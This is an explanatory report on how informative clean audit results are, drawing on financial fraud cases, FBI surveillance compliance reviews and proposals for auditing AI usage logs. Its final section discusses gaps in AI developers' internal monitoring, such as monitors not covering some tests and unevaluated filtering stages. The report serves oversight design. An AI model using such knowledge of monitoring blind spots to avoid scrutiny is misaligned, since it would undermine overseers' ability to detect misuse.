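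Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. If they had been, the ratio would be too low. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny should have faded, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is harder to accept. By one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of frauds at the former clients, the normal chance of a fraud coming to light would be 26% rather than 33%. The researchers therefore treat one in three as an upper limit.

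The estimate has other limits. It covers frauds exposed by anyone, not just auditors, so it doesn't measure the sensitivity of audits alone. The frauds are also only alleged, because companies settled before a court could rule on intent. And the data are more than 20 years old.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, though the ratio for class actions, 0.47, would give 7%. If 10% is right, there was still about a 7% chance that a large company with no exposed fraud was committing one. A clean public record was therefore about as informative as the audit with a 30% detection probability in the earlier example.

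### Who finds the frauds that do come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds people committed against their employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal auditors 15% and management reviews 13%. External auditors were the first to detect 2%.

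That 2% is a share of the frauds that somebody caught, not the chance that an external audit catches a fraud. Most of those frauds were not the kind that external auditors look for. The median loss was $104,000, which would hardly affect a large company's accounts, and only 6% of cases involved false financial statements. Multiplying the 2% by the one-third from the Andersen estimate would also be wrong, because ACFE's cases are mostly thefts by staff, while Dyck and colleagues studied companies that misled investors.

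ACFE's figures are more useful for comparing offenders. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months and caused a median loss of $50,000, while the medians for owners and executives were 23 months and $475,000. This fits the expectation that senior insiders are harder to catch. The true gap may be larger, since undiscovered frauds don't appear in the data.

Most offenders also tampered with the evidence. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. Auditors looking for deliberate misuse of AI should therefore expect someone to have tried to falsify the surrounding records, even if the usage log is secure.

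Tips may be less common in cases of AI misuse. Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's cases, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These people often notice a fraud because they handle the invoices or lose the money. An executive who has an AI system search employees' messages may need no accomplice, and the employees may never learn about it. Forethought worries about AI replacing staff who could refuse an order, and those staff could also have reported it.

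### What inspections of auditors measure

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. The most serious deficiency it reports is that auditors signed their opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with this deficiency at the six largest firms.

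| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025. Rates elsewhere can be much higher. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025.

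A deficient audit could have missed a fraud, but the company may not have committed one. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists eight of 64 audits as deficient, and none of the eight led to a corrected opinion. The inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not its books.

The rates also don't describe a firm's audits as a whole. At KPMG, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they looked risky, 12 at random and four to study particular topics. All eight deficient audits were among the risky ones. Inspectors found no deficiencies in the 12 random audits, but this is weak evidence about the rest, since the 95% upper bound on the deficiency rate is 22%. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit.

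Some observers doubt that the sharp fall in 2025 came from better auditing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's improvement would occur by chance only once in 14,000 times. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests the board may have removed findings after firms objected, but concedes this is speculation because the process is confidential.

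EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The calculation rules out luck, but it can't distinguish better auditing from more lenient inspection or a different choice of audits, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years. The Big Four's rate had also been as low as 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Similarly, if a company reported fewer violations in its AI logs from one year to the next, the cause could be fewer actual violations, more lenient review or a different choice of logs.

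### Madoff and the call that nobody made

Bernard Madoff, an investment manager in New York, ran a $65 billion Ponzi scheme. He paid some clients with money from others and sent clients statements listing trades he hadn't made. The SEC examined his firms several times without discovering the fraud. After the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed it, reviewing nine examinations going back to 1990.

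The SEC's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations*, which consultants carried out for the inspector general, reports that examiners didn't understand how Madoff was supposed to execute and settle his trades. The examiners noticed contradictions but left many unresolved. They also never checked his statements with his clients, although several were investment funds whose records the SEC had the power to inspect.

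Above all, the examiners didn't obtain trading data from anyone independent of Madoff. One obvious source was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds which securities. According to ABA Journal, Madoff told the inspector general's staff that he had expected the SEC to call DTC and end the fraud within days. The SEC never made that call, and Kotz concluded that DTC's records would have shown immediately that Madoff was trading far less than he claimed.

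On another occasion, examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulatory body for independent data. Courthouse News reports that they never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Kotz's expert believed the data would have exposed the scheme. Kotz (2009) told the Senate that his office later obtained records from DTC and two other independent bodies.

The examinations failed because their evidence came from the person being examined. Repeating them did little to fix this, because all nine could fail for the same reason if they relied on the same false records.

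A business or government agency that buys access to an AI model could have its usage logs checked against the provider's records, much as an auditor could have checked Madoff's reported trades against the records of the Depository Trust Company. Comparing totals would have been enough to expose Madoff because he reported so many false trades, but it could miss a single session deleted from a usage log.

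An AI developer that runs its own model on its own chips may have no such outside record. Its auditors might have to compare records that different teams inside the company control.

### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a payments company in the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. EY approved its accounts for years. Much of Wirecard's reported business came through three partner companies, which were supposed to process card payments for customers Wirecard referred to them. The Financial Times published internal figures showing that the partners had provided just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

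Most of the money that the partners supposedly paid didn't reach Wirecard's own bank accounts. A trustee was meant to hold it in escrow as security in case the partners suffered losses. Wirecard had confirmations from the trustee and the partners as evidence that the money existed.

After the newspaper questioned whether some of the customers were real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG's German firm in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains that a forensic investigation can trace transactions to their origin and demand stronger evidence than a yearly audit does. The investigators therefore asked for the original payment data, the partners' contracts with merchants, and statements from the banks that held the money.

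Wirecard couldn't produce most of the evidence KPMG needed for 2016 to 2018. Bank statements supported only €85 million of the partners' payments. For about €1 billion more, KPMG's only evidence was the trustee's word, and the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and stopped answering Wirecard's questions. Almost all the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. Some arrived months late, and others in the last week of the investigation.

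KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed. The next day, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that the investigators had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. The result was clean only because the investigators couldn't carry out the check.

Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". As evidence, it cited the contracts, invoices and confirmations from partners and trustees that KPMG had just found insufficient.

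EY's checks for the 2019 accounts exposed the problem. According to BTW Media, Wirecard disclosed on June 18, 2020 that EY could not obtain enough evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts and that there were signs of false confirmations. Four days later, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the company announced that the money was missing. Its board thought the money probably did not exist. A Munich court later declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated Wirecard's assets. The court did not have to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

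As with Madoff, the audit failed mainly because it relied on evidence from interested parties, but its scope was also a problem. The Financial Times reported that neither EY nor its affiliates audited the two subsidiaries in Dubai and Ireland through which much of the partner business ran. An AI audit would have a similar gap if a contractor used AI on an agency's behalf and the auditors accepted a quarterly letter as assurance that the contractor had found no misuse. To check this themselves, the auditors would need the contractor's transcripts, preferably from the AI provider.

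Wirecard supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG had found no material difference between them and the accounts, and no serious reason to doubt the data, but it said it hadn't completed its checks and would draw no conclusions about other periods. A large set of records, such as a usage log, can agree perfectly with a company's other figures even if none of the recorded events happened.

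Readers should also become more suspicious when auditors can't get the records they need, if honest organisations can usually produce them. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability of fraud, and thinks a fraudulent company would fail to produce its bank statements 80% of the time but an honest one only 5% of the time. If the company fails to produce them, the reader's probability should rise to 64%. Even if honest companies failed 20% of the time, it should rise to 31%. The same reasoning applies to missing AI logs, although privacy rules and short retention periods give honest organisations more reasons not to produce them.

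### KPMG and the leaked inspection list

Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG's US firm obtained confidential information from the PCAOB, the regulator that inspects auditors, about which of the firm's audits it planned to inspect. Senior staff then had colleagues review and revise the paperwork for some of those audits, after KPMG had issued its opinions. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

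The inspections failed because the firm knew in advance what the inspectors had selected. It had an incentive to use that knowledge because it wanted to improve its poor inspection results. Such a leak defeats random selection as well as risk-based selection, because it happens after the inspectors have chosen.

Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 20% are deficient, and inspectors choose 60 at random. The inspectors would expect to find about 12 deficient audits. If the firm learns beforehand which 60 they chose and repairs 80% of the deficient ones, the inspectors will find two or three and report a rate of about 4%. The other 940 audits will still include about 188 deficient ones.

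Inspectors could reveal the difference between listed and unlisted audits by adding ten unlisted ones at the last minute. If 20% of unlisted audits were deficient, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten was deficient. A much higher deficiency rate among the unlisted audits would suggest that the list had leaked, although ten audits are too few to prove it.

If a usage log is append-only and accurate, an employee who learns which sessions the auditors will read can't rewrite them, whereas an auditor can alter its own files before an inspection. But auditors of a usage log also rely on explanations from outside it, such as a ticket authorising a manager to open someone's messages. An official with a week's notice could create and backdate that ticket. The auditors should secure copies of such records before they reveal which sessions they have chosen.

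### What the profession says an audit promises

In response to these failures, auditors point out that they promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, not a guarantee or a search for every fraud. Tracing every payment to its source, as KPMG tried to do at Wirecard, would make a yearly audit extremely expensive. Auditors also argue that their work prevents frauds, which a count of failures cannot include.

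Scope explains much of ACFE's data, since an external auditor who misses an employee's $50,000 theft at a large company may have done nothing wrong. It also explains why audit firms object when people treat inspection results as grades. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

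The limits of what auditors promise don't excuse the audits of Wirecard. Auditing standards cover material misstatements from fraud as well as error, and €1.9 billion of missing cash is clearly material. The deficiency rates are also a problem for the profession, because they count audits in which inspectors thought the auditors lacked the evidence to support even that limited promise.

The Andersen figures also suggest that auditors can find more when they have reason to look. Auditors exposed securities fraud at 2.0% of Andersen's former clients, compared with 0.6% of other companies. There were only 21 such cases, and the former clients' new auditors had a fresh start. But they presumably used much the same methods as auditors elsewhere, so part of the difference probably came from suspicion and fear of another scandal. The Gujarat trial, which changed how auditors were chosen and paid,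 supports the same conclusion.

Deterrence is harder to test. Dyck and colleagues deliberately excluded it by counting only frauds that began before anyone expected Andersen to collapse. They estimate how many frauds stay hidden, but not how many more there would be without audits. By the earlier threshold formula, a one-in-three chance of exposure would deter a rational person whose gain was less than half the penalty. That could be many people, even if 10% of large companies still committed fraud.

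ACFE reports that organisations with surprise audits had roughly half the median loss of those without, and detected frauds in roughly half the time. This may be because better-run organisations are more likely to hold surprise audits. Every organisation in the survey had also suffered a fraud, so the comparison can't show how many frauds the audits prevented. The experiment in Gujarat is better evidence, since plants under the stricter system reduced their pollution.

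An audit that deters ordinary employees may not deter the people in charge, as the inspection game showed. One of the world's largest accounting firms audited Wirecard every year, and the company still reported money that its own board later said probably didn't exist.

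## Inspectors general and intelligence compliance reviews

US inspectors general and intelligence lawyers have audited officials' use of surveillance powers for years. They can do so because federal agents who want to read someone's communications usually have to record what they asked for and why. These reviews, in which the possible offenders are government officials, are a closer precedent for AI audits than financial audits are.

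### Twenty-nine applications

To wiretap or search someone in the United States as a suspected spy or terrorist, the FBI applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The target doesn't know about the application and has no lawyer there, so the judge depends on the FBI to get the facts right. After the court complained about errors in 2000, the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures. These require an agent to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in the application, and a supervisor to sign a form confirming that the support is there.

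In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications to monitor one American during an investigation linked to the 2016 election. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the follow-up, in which inspectors checked whether those four were an anomaly. The FBI had 3,399 applications concerning Americans and US residents over five years. The inspectors visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications by judgment rather than at random.

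The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of the 29 applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether one had ever existed. The inspectors read the other 25 files and found problems in every one, averaging about 20 per application. The Justice Department later told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The files lacked proper support for another 209 statements, but the FBI found that support elsewhere.

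A sample chosen by judgment can't provide an error rate for all 3,399 applications. But after problems turned up in all 25 files reviewed, it was hard to argue that the first four applications were an anomaly.

The department considered four of the 209 errors material, and thought none of them undermined the case for surveillance. In one of the four, agents wrote that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target was trying to provoke the police. In one error the department called non-material, agents wrote that the target had returned from a country of particular concern, but the file named a country on a different continent.

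The FBI pointed out that reviewers flagged only 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications, and considered one a material error. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that the applications were mostly wrong. But the inspectors objected to public statements that emphasized misspellings and wrong dates, because 124 of the 201 non-material errors known by then were of other kinds.

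The FBI also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications and found at least 183 missing or incomplete, or about 2.6%. The rate in the inspectors' sample was much higher, at four in 29. At the FBI's rate, a random sample of 29 would include four or more such files less than 1% of the time, so either the choice of offices mattered or the field offices' own counts missed some files. In November 2020, the department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its files. An FBI official told the inspectors that a file counted as "accounted for" if the office had rebuilt it before the deadline.

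### What earlier reviewers had reported

FBI lawyers were already checking one or two applications per field office every six months, and Justice Department lawyers visited 25 to 30 offices a year. The inspectors read 34 reports from these earlier reviews. The reviewers had listed about 390 issues and judged none of them material.

The earlier reviewers had noticed plenty of errors, but the FBI had to tell the Justice Department only about those it thought might be material. The department's lawyers were supposed to help decide which errors were material, but they said the FBI had never asked them. If the 390 issues had been material as often as the errors in the 29 applications, about seven would have been material. This comparison is rough because the reviews covered different applications and the rate is based on only four material errors.

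The Justice Department also used to tell field offices in advance which applications it would review, and FBI policy recommended that supervisors recheck those files beforehand. As with KPMG's leaked inspection list, this preparation could make the files that weren't reviewed look better than they were. Reviewers still found many errors, which suggests that supervisors often skipped or rushed the recheck. The department has since decided to stop giving notice.

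The inspectors' review also missed errors. Of the 209 errors, 162 related to concerns the inspectors had raised, and FBI lawyers found the other 47 when they rechecked the applications. The Woods Procedures also check only whether the facts in an application are supported. An agent could satisfy them while leaving out evidence in the target's favour, so in May 2020 the department began separate checks for omissions.

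### Searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from phone and internet companies without an individual court order. The data includes messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners. FBI staff may search it for an American's name or email address, but only if they have specific facts suggesting the search will produce foreign intelligence.

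The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers audited these searches for several years after the law passed in 2008 and found no significant problems. From about 2016, they found a growing number of violations. The early clean results were weak evidence because, until 2019, FBI staff didn't have to write down why they had searched for an American. The surveillance court said in 2018 that this had limited the lawyers' ability to check the searches.

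Later audits uncovered searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many violations came from batch jobs, in which an employee searched for a long list of people under one justification. The software also included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff broke the rules without knowing it. The Wikipedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches around 2020 and early 2021.

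In 2021 the court doubted one clean result. The FBI needed the court's permission to read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It had never asked, although the department had reported several violations of that rule. When the department reported that the FBI had made no such searches about Americans in three months, the court wrote that the claim "strains credulity."

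Congress banned nearly all such searches in 2024. PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, notes that the FBI has not reported an improper one since. That clean record is more believable because the software now blocks any search that a user labels as being only for evidence of a crime. But a user could get past the block by choosing a different label, so the record still depends partly on users labeling their searches honestly.

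### What the reforms achieved

In 2021, the FBI changed its software to leave out Section 702 data unless the user asked for it, and made staff get a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. It also replaced a menu of ready-made reasons with a text box where staff had to explain each search for an American. The 2024 law then required approval for almost every such search and a Justice Department audit of all of them within 180 days.

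| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A single investigation of foreign hackers accounts for most of the rise in 2021. The latest figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

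Compliance also improved. In the first year under the new law, the department's lawyers found that 127 of 9,089 searches broke the rules. Sixty-eight of those failed the legal standard for a search, but 37 of the 68 failed only because of typing errors. In 18 cases, about one in 500 searches, the employee didn't have enough facts to justify the search.

The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of sampled searches from 2020 and 2021 met the legal standard, and 96% did a year later. The figure for the 9,089 searches was 99.3%. The improvement is large, though the comparison is imperfect because the earlier samples included another kind of surveillance data. The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the problems and lists several reforms that helped, but declines to conclude from one good year that the problems are over.

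The reforms may also have discouraged legitimate searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were no longer running searches they should run, and could miss a threat. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail." None of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so, and nobody had studied why searches declined. An employer who audits AI use strictly could face the same problem. Violations would fall whether employees became more careful or stopped using the system for work it was meant to help with.

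### How the totals depend on counting

The government originally reported 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The lower figures in the table count repeated searches for the same term only once. This change in counting reduced the 2022 total by about 85,000, though what FBI staff had done was the same. The 9,089 searches that the lawyers audited may include repeats, which would partly explain why that number is so much higher than the published totals for 2024 and 2025.

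The compliance rate also depends on which searches the lawyers audit. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, gives a newer rate of 98.9%. That rate covers only searches that FBI staff labeled as searches for Americans. If an employee labels an American as a foreigner, the search can go ahead without the required approval and be left out of the full audit.

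The department's lawyers checked some of the searches that staff had labelled as being for foreigners, which is much like reading an unflagged sample. Of about 11,000 such searches, they found that 66, or 0.6%, were for Americans. One employee who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them.

How much that rate matters depends on how many searches carry the foreign label. If there were 500,000 in a year, 0.6% would be 3,000 unaudited searches for Americans, about a third as many as the 9,089 that the lawyers reviewed. The 98.6% compliance rate covers only the audited searches, so it would not show whether those 3,000 complied.

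### Clicks that nobody counted as searches

The FBI's main search system had a filter that listed everyone in contact with a surveillance target. An employee could pick a name from the list and read that person's messages. The FBI hadn't treated this as a separate search, so the system didn't require approval or a reason and kept no record of individual uses.

Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024. They have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it and have found other problems that way. They decided that using the filter counted as a search and told the FBI to switch it off. The FBI turned it back on in 2025, after changing the system to record each use and apply the usual rules.

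The lawyers thought most of the earlier uses would probably have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search that an employee had already made. They couldn't check this because there were no records. Some of the uses probably broke the rules on approval and record-keeping, and none of these is among the 127 violations.

The dispute has since spread to other tools. According to an anonymous source cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the surveillance court renewed the programme on March 17, 2026, but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the programme, cites press reports that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice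 Department's approval. It argues that the 2025 totals for the FBI, NSA and CIA are therefore incomplete. The court's opinion was still classified when the institute wrote, so outsiders couldn't judge how many searches were involved.

EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general review, which found that FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed over basic terms. Poor communication between them also delayed reports of violations to the court.

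AI systems will raise similar questions. Suppose an assistant reads a manager's inbox and offers to summarize everything one employee has written. A manager who clicks on the offer has in effect searched for that employee without typing a request. An audit that counted only typed prompts would miss this search, even if it covered every prompt.

### Spying on partners at the NSA

Most of the FBI's violations seem to have come from carelessness or misunderstanding, but the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, has disclosed deliberate misuse. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NSA inspector general George Ellard described 12 confirmed cases since 2003. Many involved employees spying on current or former partners. The cases came to light in different ways, as four of them show.

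| What the employee did | How it came to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for six email addresses of an ex-girlfriend on the first day with access | A review of the search logs | Four days |
| Listened to the calls of several women, out of nine whose numbers he had monitored | A woman he was seeing became suspicious | Up to five years |
| Monitored a girlfriend's phone for a month | He admitted it during a polygraph process before retiring | Two years |
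| Looked up a girlfriend's phone records | He disclosed it before a polygraph test | Seven years |

The log review worked well in the first case. In the others, the NSA learned of the misuse years later from a suspicious partner or the offender. As with exposed frauds, the true number could be much higher than 12. Most employers don't give polygraph tests, so a company with similar logs and misconduct might have discovered fewer cases and reported a cleaner record.

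### Reasons that officers type into a box

Police databases often require officers to give a reason for each search. In May 2025, an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched a network of more than 83,000 licence-plate cameras for a woman. The officer's stated reason was that she had had an abortion. The technology news site 404 Media found the entry in the search records. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

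That October, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The search log entry had attracted attention because the officer gave an unusually specific reason. If the officer had typed "welfare check" or "investigation", the search would have looked routine, and the reason would have matched the sheriff's later explanation.

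Auditors need to compare the stated reason for a search with something that the searcher wrote for another purpose, such as the case file. The FBI's internal auditors do a version of this by comparing each search for an American with the form on which a lawyer approved it. This catches people who search for something other than what the lawyer approved, but it would be less useful against someone who gave the lawyer a false reason.

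AI users rarely have to state a reason for their requests. A long conversation can reveal more about someone's purpose than a brief stated reason would, but a short request to summarise a colleague's messages might reveal nothing about it.

### What inspectors examine about AI

Inspectors general have begun to review their agencies' use of AI, but they have mostly examined whether the agencies have the right controls. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026, covers 82 uses of AI at the Department of Agriculture. Seventy-three of them lacked the security authorisation the department requires before a system goes into operation. The department had also not updated its policies to cover AI.

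The inspectors couldn't verify that the list of 82 was complete, because the department compiled it by asking staff once a year to report what they were using. An office that had adopted an AI tool without permission would have little reason to mention it. The department agreed to keep the list up to date and to check for AI when it buys technology.

The inspector general for the IRS found that staff had tested the data behind AI systems but had often failed to document the tests. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that four of the five cases had no testing documentation. The agency accepted the recommendations and said it had already introduced standard procedures.

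Congress asked the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General to assess how well the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were following a law meant partly to speed up the adoption of AI. In *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the inspectors credited the FBI with an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of its AI uses. But the FBI told them that commercial software may contain AI features that a buyer can't verify, so even an inventory compiled in good faith could be incomplete.

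None of these reviews included a search of usage logs for misuse. The Veterans Affairs inspectors came closest because they looked at prompts, but they saw only those that staff had chosen to share. Starting with inventories and controls makes sense, because auditors can't ask for the logs of a system they don't know about. But the lack of misuse findings doesn't show that there was no misuse, because an inspector who checks whether a system has a security certificate has almost no chance of discovering that an official used it to compile files on critics.

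### Whether inspectors can report what they find

The FBI's internal audit office illustrates how an agency can weaken oversight without interfering in a particular audit. In early 2025, the unit that audits national security work had three full-time employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. That March, the FBI told staff that it would move the whole office into another division and abolish the senior post in charge of it. The inspector general found the team competent but couldn't yet tell whether the reorganization would make the team less effective.

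The FBI also rejected the inspectors' recommendation to record refused requests for its most sensitive searches. The deputy director must personally approve any search for an American politician, political organisation or journalist, and the FBI keeps records of approved requests. It replied that recording refusals would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, since a refused request doesn't lead to a search. But an auditor who sees only approvals can't tell whether a deputy director is refusing requests to search for allies while approving similar requests about opponents.

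The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving these searches. According to the FBI, its director is its only political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI said it had appointed him as a career executive through its usual process. Bongino declined a voluntary interview, and the inspectors decided not to try to compel one, mainly because he had held the post for only a few weeks of the period under review.

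The legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end on April 20, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that surveillance under court orders from March 2026 can continue for up to a year after those orders, even if Congress doesn't renew the law. The surveillance could therefore outlast the audit duty, although the FBI told the inspector general that it would keep working with the Justice Department to review every search for an American.

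The inspectors can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Veterans Affairs and Agriculture, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. Trump called such dismissals common, and the administration argued in court that the Constitution allows a president to remove these officials. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but didn't reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

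In *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, Katz and Alms (2026) describe cancelled reports and deleted web pages. They calculate that inspectors general at cabinet departments published 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. Political pressure could explain the decline, but so could a loss of staff. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary.

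Inspector general offices have continued to publish criticism since the dismissals, including the Veterans Affairs review of AI chat tools and the Agriculture review, both from 2026. But both dealt with weak controls, which a department can admit to and fix without anyone senior losing a job. The reviews are therefore poor evidence of what an inspector general would do after finding that the secretary had misused an AI system.

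Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a secretary has done so, and a 40% chance that inspectors would discover it if so. If the inspectors would certainly publish what they found, a clean result should lower the reader's estimate to about 6%. If they would publish only one time in four because they feared dismissal, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

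## Audit designs that make a clean result more informative

Many of the weaknesses described so far have practical remedies. Someone other than the audited organisation can choose the records, test the reviewers or pay the auditor. These changes cost money, and some expose private or secret information, so few organisations are likely to adopt them all.

### Choosing what the auditors see

Publishing a coverage statement is probably the easiest improvement. It lists the systems the audit covered, the share of use each one logged and the uses the audit left out. Without it, readers may assume that a clean result for one system applies to the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this mistake called "portfolio blindness", in which auditors confirm that a company's flagship product is under control but miss a riskier system elsewhere.

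A statement of monitoring coverage should name each kind of use that nobody monitors, not just give a single percentage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a gap of less than 0.1% in its monitoring, yet its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An insider could use a list of unmonitored uses to find where nobody is looking, so the company might give auditors the exact list and publish only broad categories.

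Auditors should also select the records themselves. Even an honest organisation can supply a misleading set, as the Hugging Face investigators found when a fuller set of transcripts changed their account. Auditors need only an index of each session's number, date and fingerprint to draw a random sample. The organisation keeps the conversations but must produce each one the auditors pick. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If a company produced only 980 of 1,000 sampled sessions, the auditors shouldn't report a clean sample of 980, because the missing 2% would correspond to about 200,000 sessions in a log of 10 million.

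Unannounced visits stop managers from preparing for the audit. Charnock and colleagues describe a version in which the company knows a check will come within an agreed period, but not when. Food hygiene inspectors in the UK work this way. An AI company would have to vet the inspectors and prepare secure laptops beforehand, free up staff at short notice and perhaps pause a large training run. If the log is accurate and append-only, surprise mainly protects the tickets and approvals that auditors compare with it from tampering.

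### Measuring what the reviewers miss

If auditors plant 60 known violations among the real records and the audit reports 54 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%. The auditors can then be 95% confident that its true sensitivity to violations like these is at least 81%.

The planted cases have to be rare, because people miss more violations when violations are rare. At one case per 1,000 sessions, reviewers must read 60,000 sessions to encounter all 60 cases, which takes 5,000 hours at five minutes per session. At one per 100, the test takes only 500 hours but probably overstates how well reviewers do in ordinary work.

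Test cases should enter the log the same way real sessions do, so that the test covers the monitor and any filter between it and a human reviewer. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its internal monitoring, and that it sometimes changed its filters without checking how many real problems the new ones would discard.

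Planted cases can't measure how well reviewers catch misuse that nobody thought to plant. Having people read a sample of unflagged conversations helps, because they may notice something the monitor's designers never imagined. However, it also exposes innocent users' private conversations to strangers.

### Evidence and auditors outside the organisation's control

When a developer runs its own models, auditors have no provider's records to check against. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting for these cases, in which auditors track how the company used its computing power and check whether its declared projects account for the total. They consider this difficult, and expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to accept the company's figures without verifying them. The method is also better suited to detecting a secret training run than to detecting an afternoon spent searching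 employees' messages, which would use too little computing power to stand out.

Employees sometimes know about misuse that left no record. A protected channel lets them tell the auditors without going through management, and Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties for whistleblowers. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so the auditors need time to check them and a way to protect the accused. They should also publish how many tips they received and resolved. If they received none, there may have been nothing to report, or employees may not have trusted the channel.

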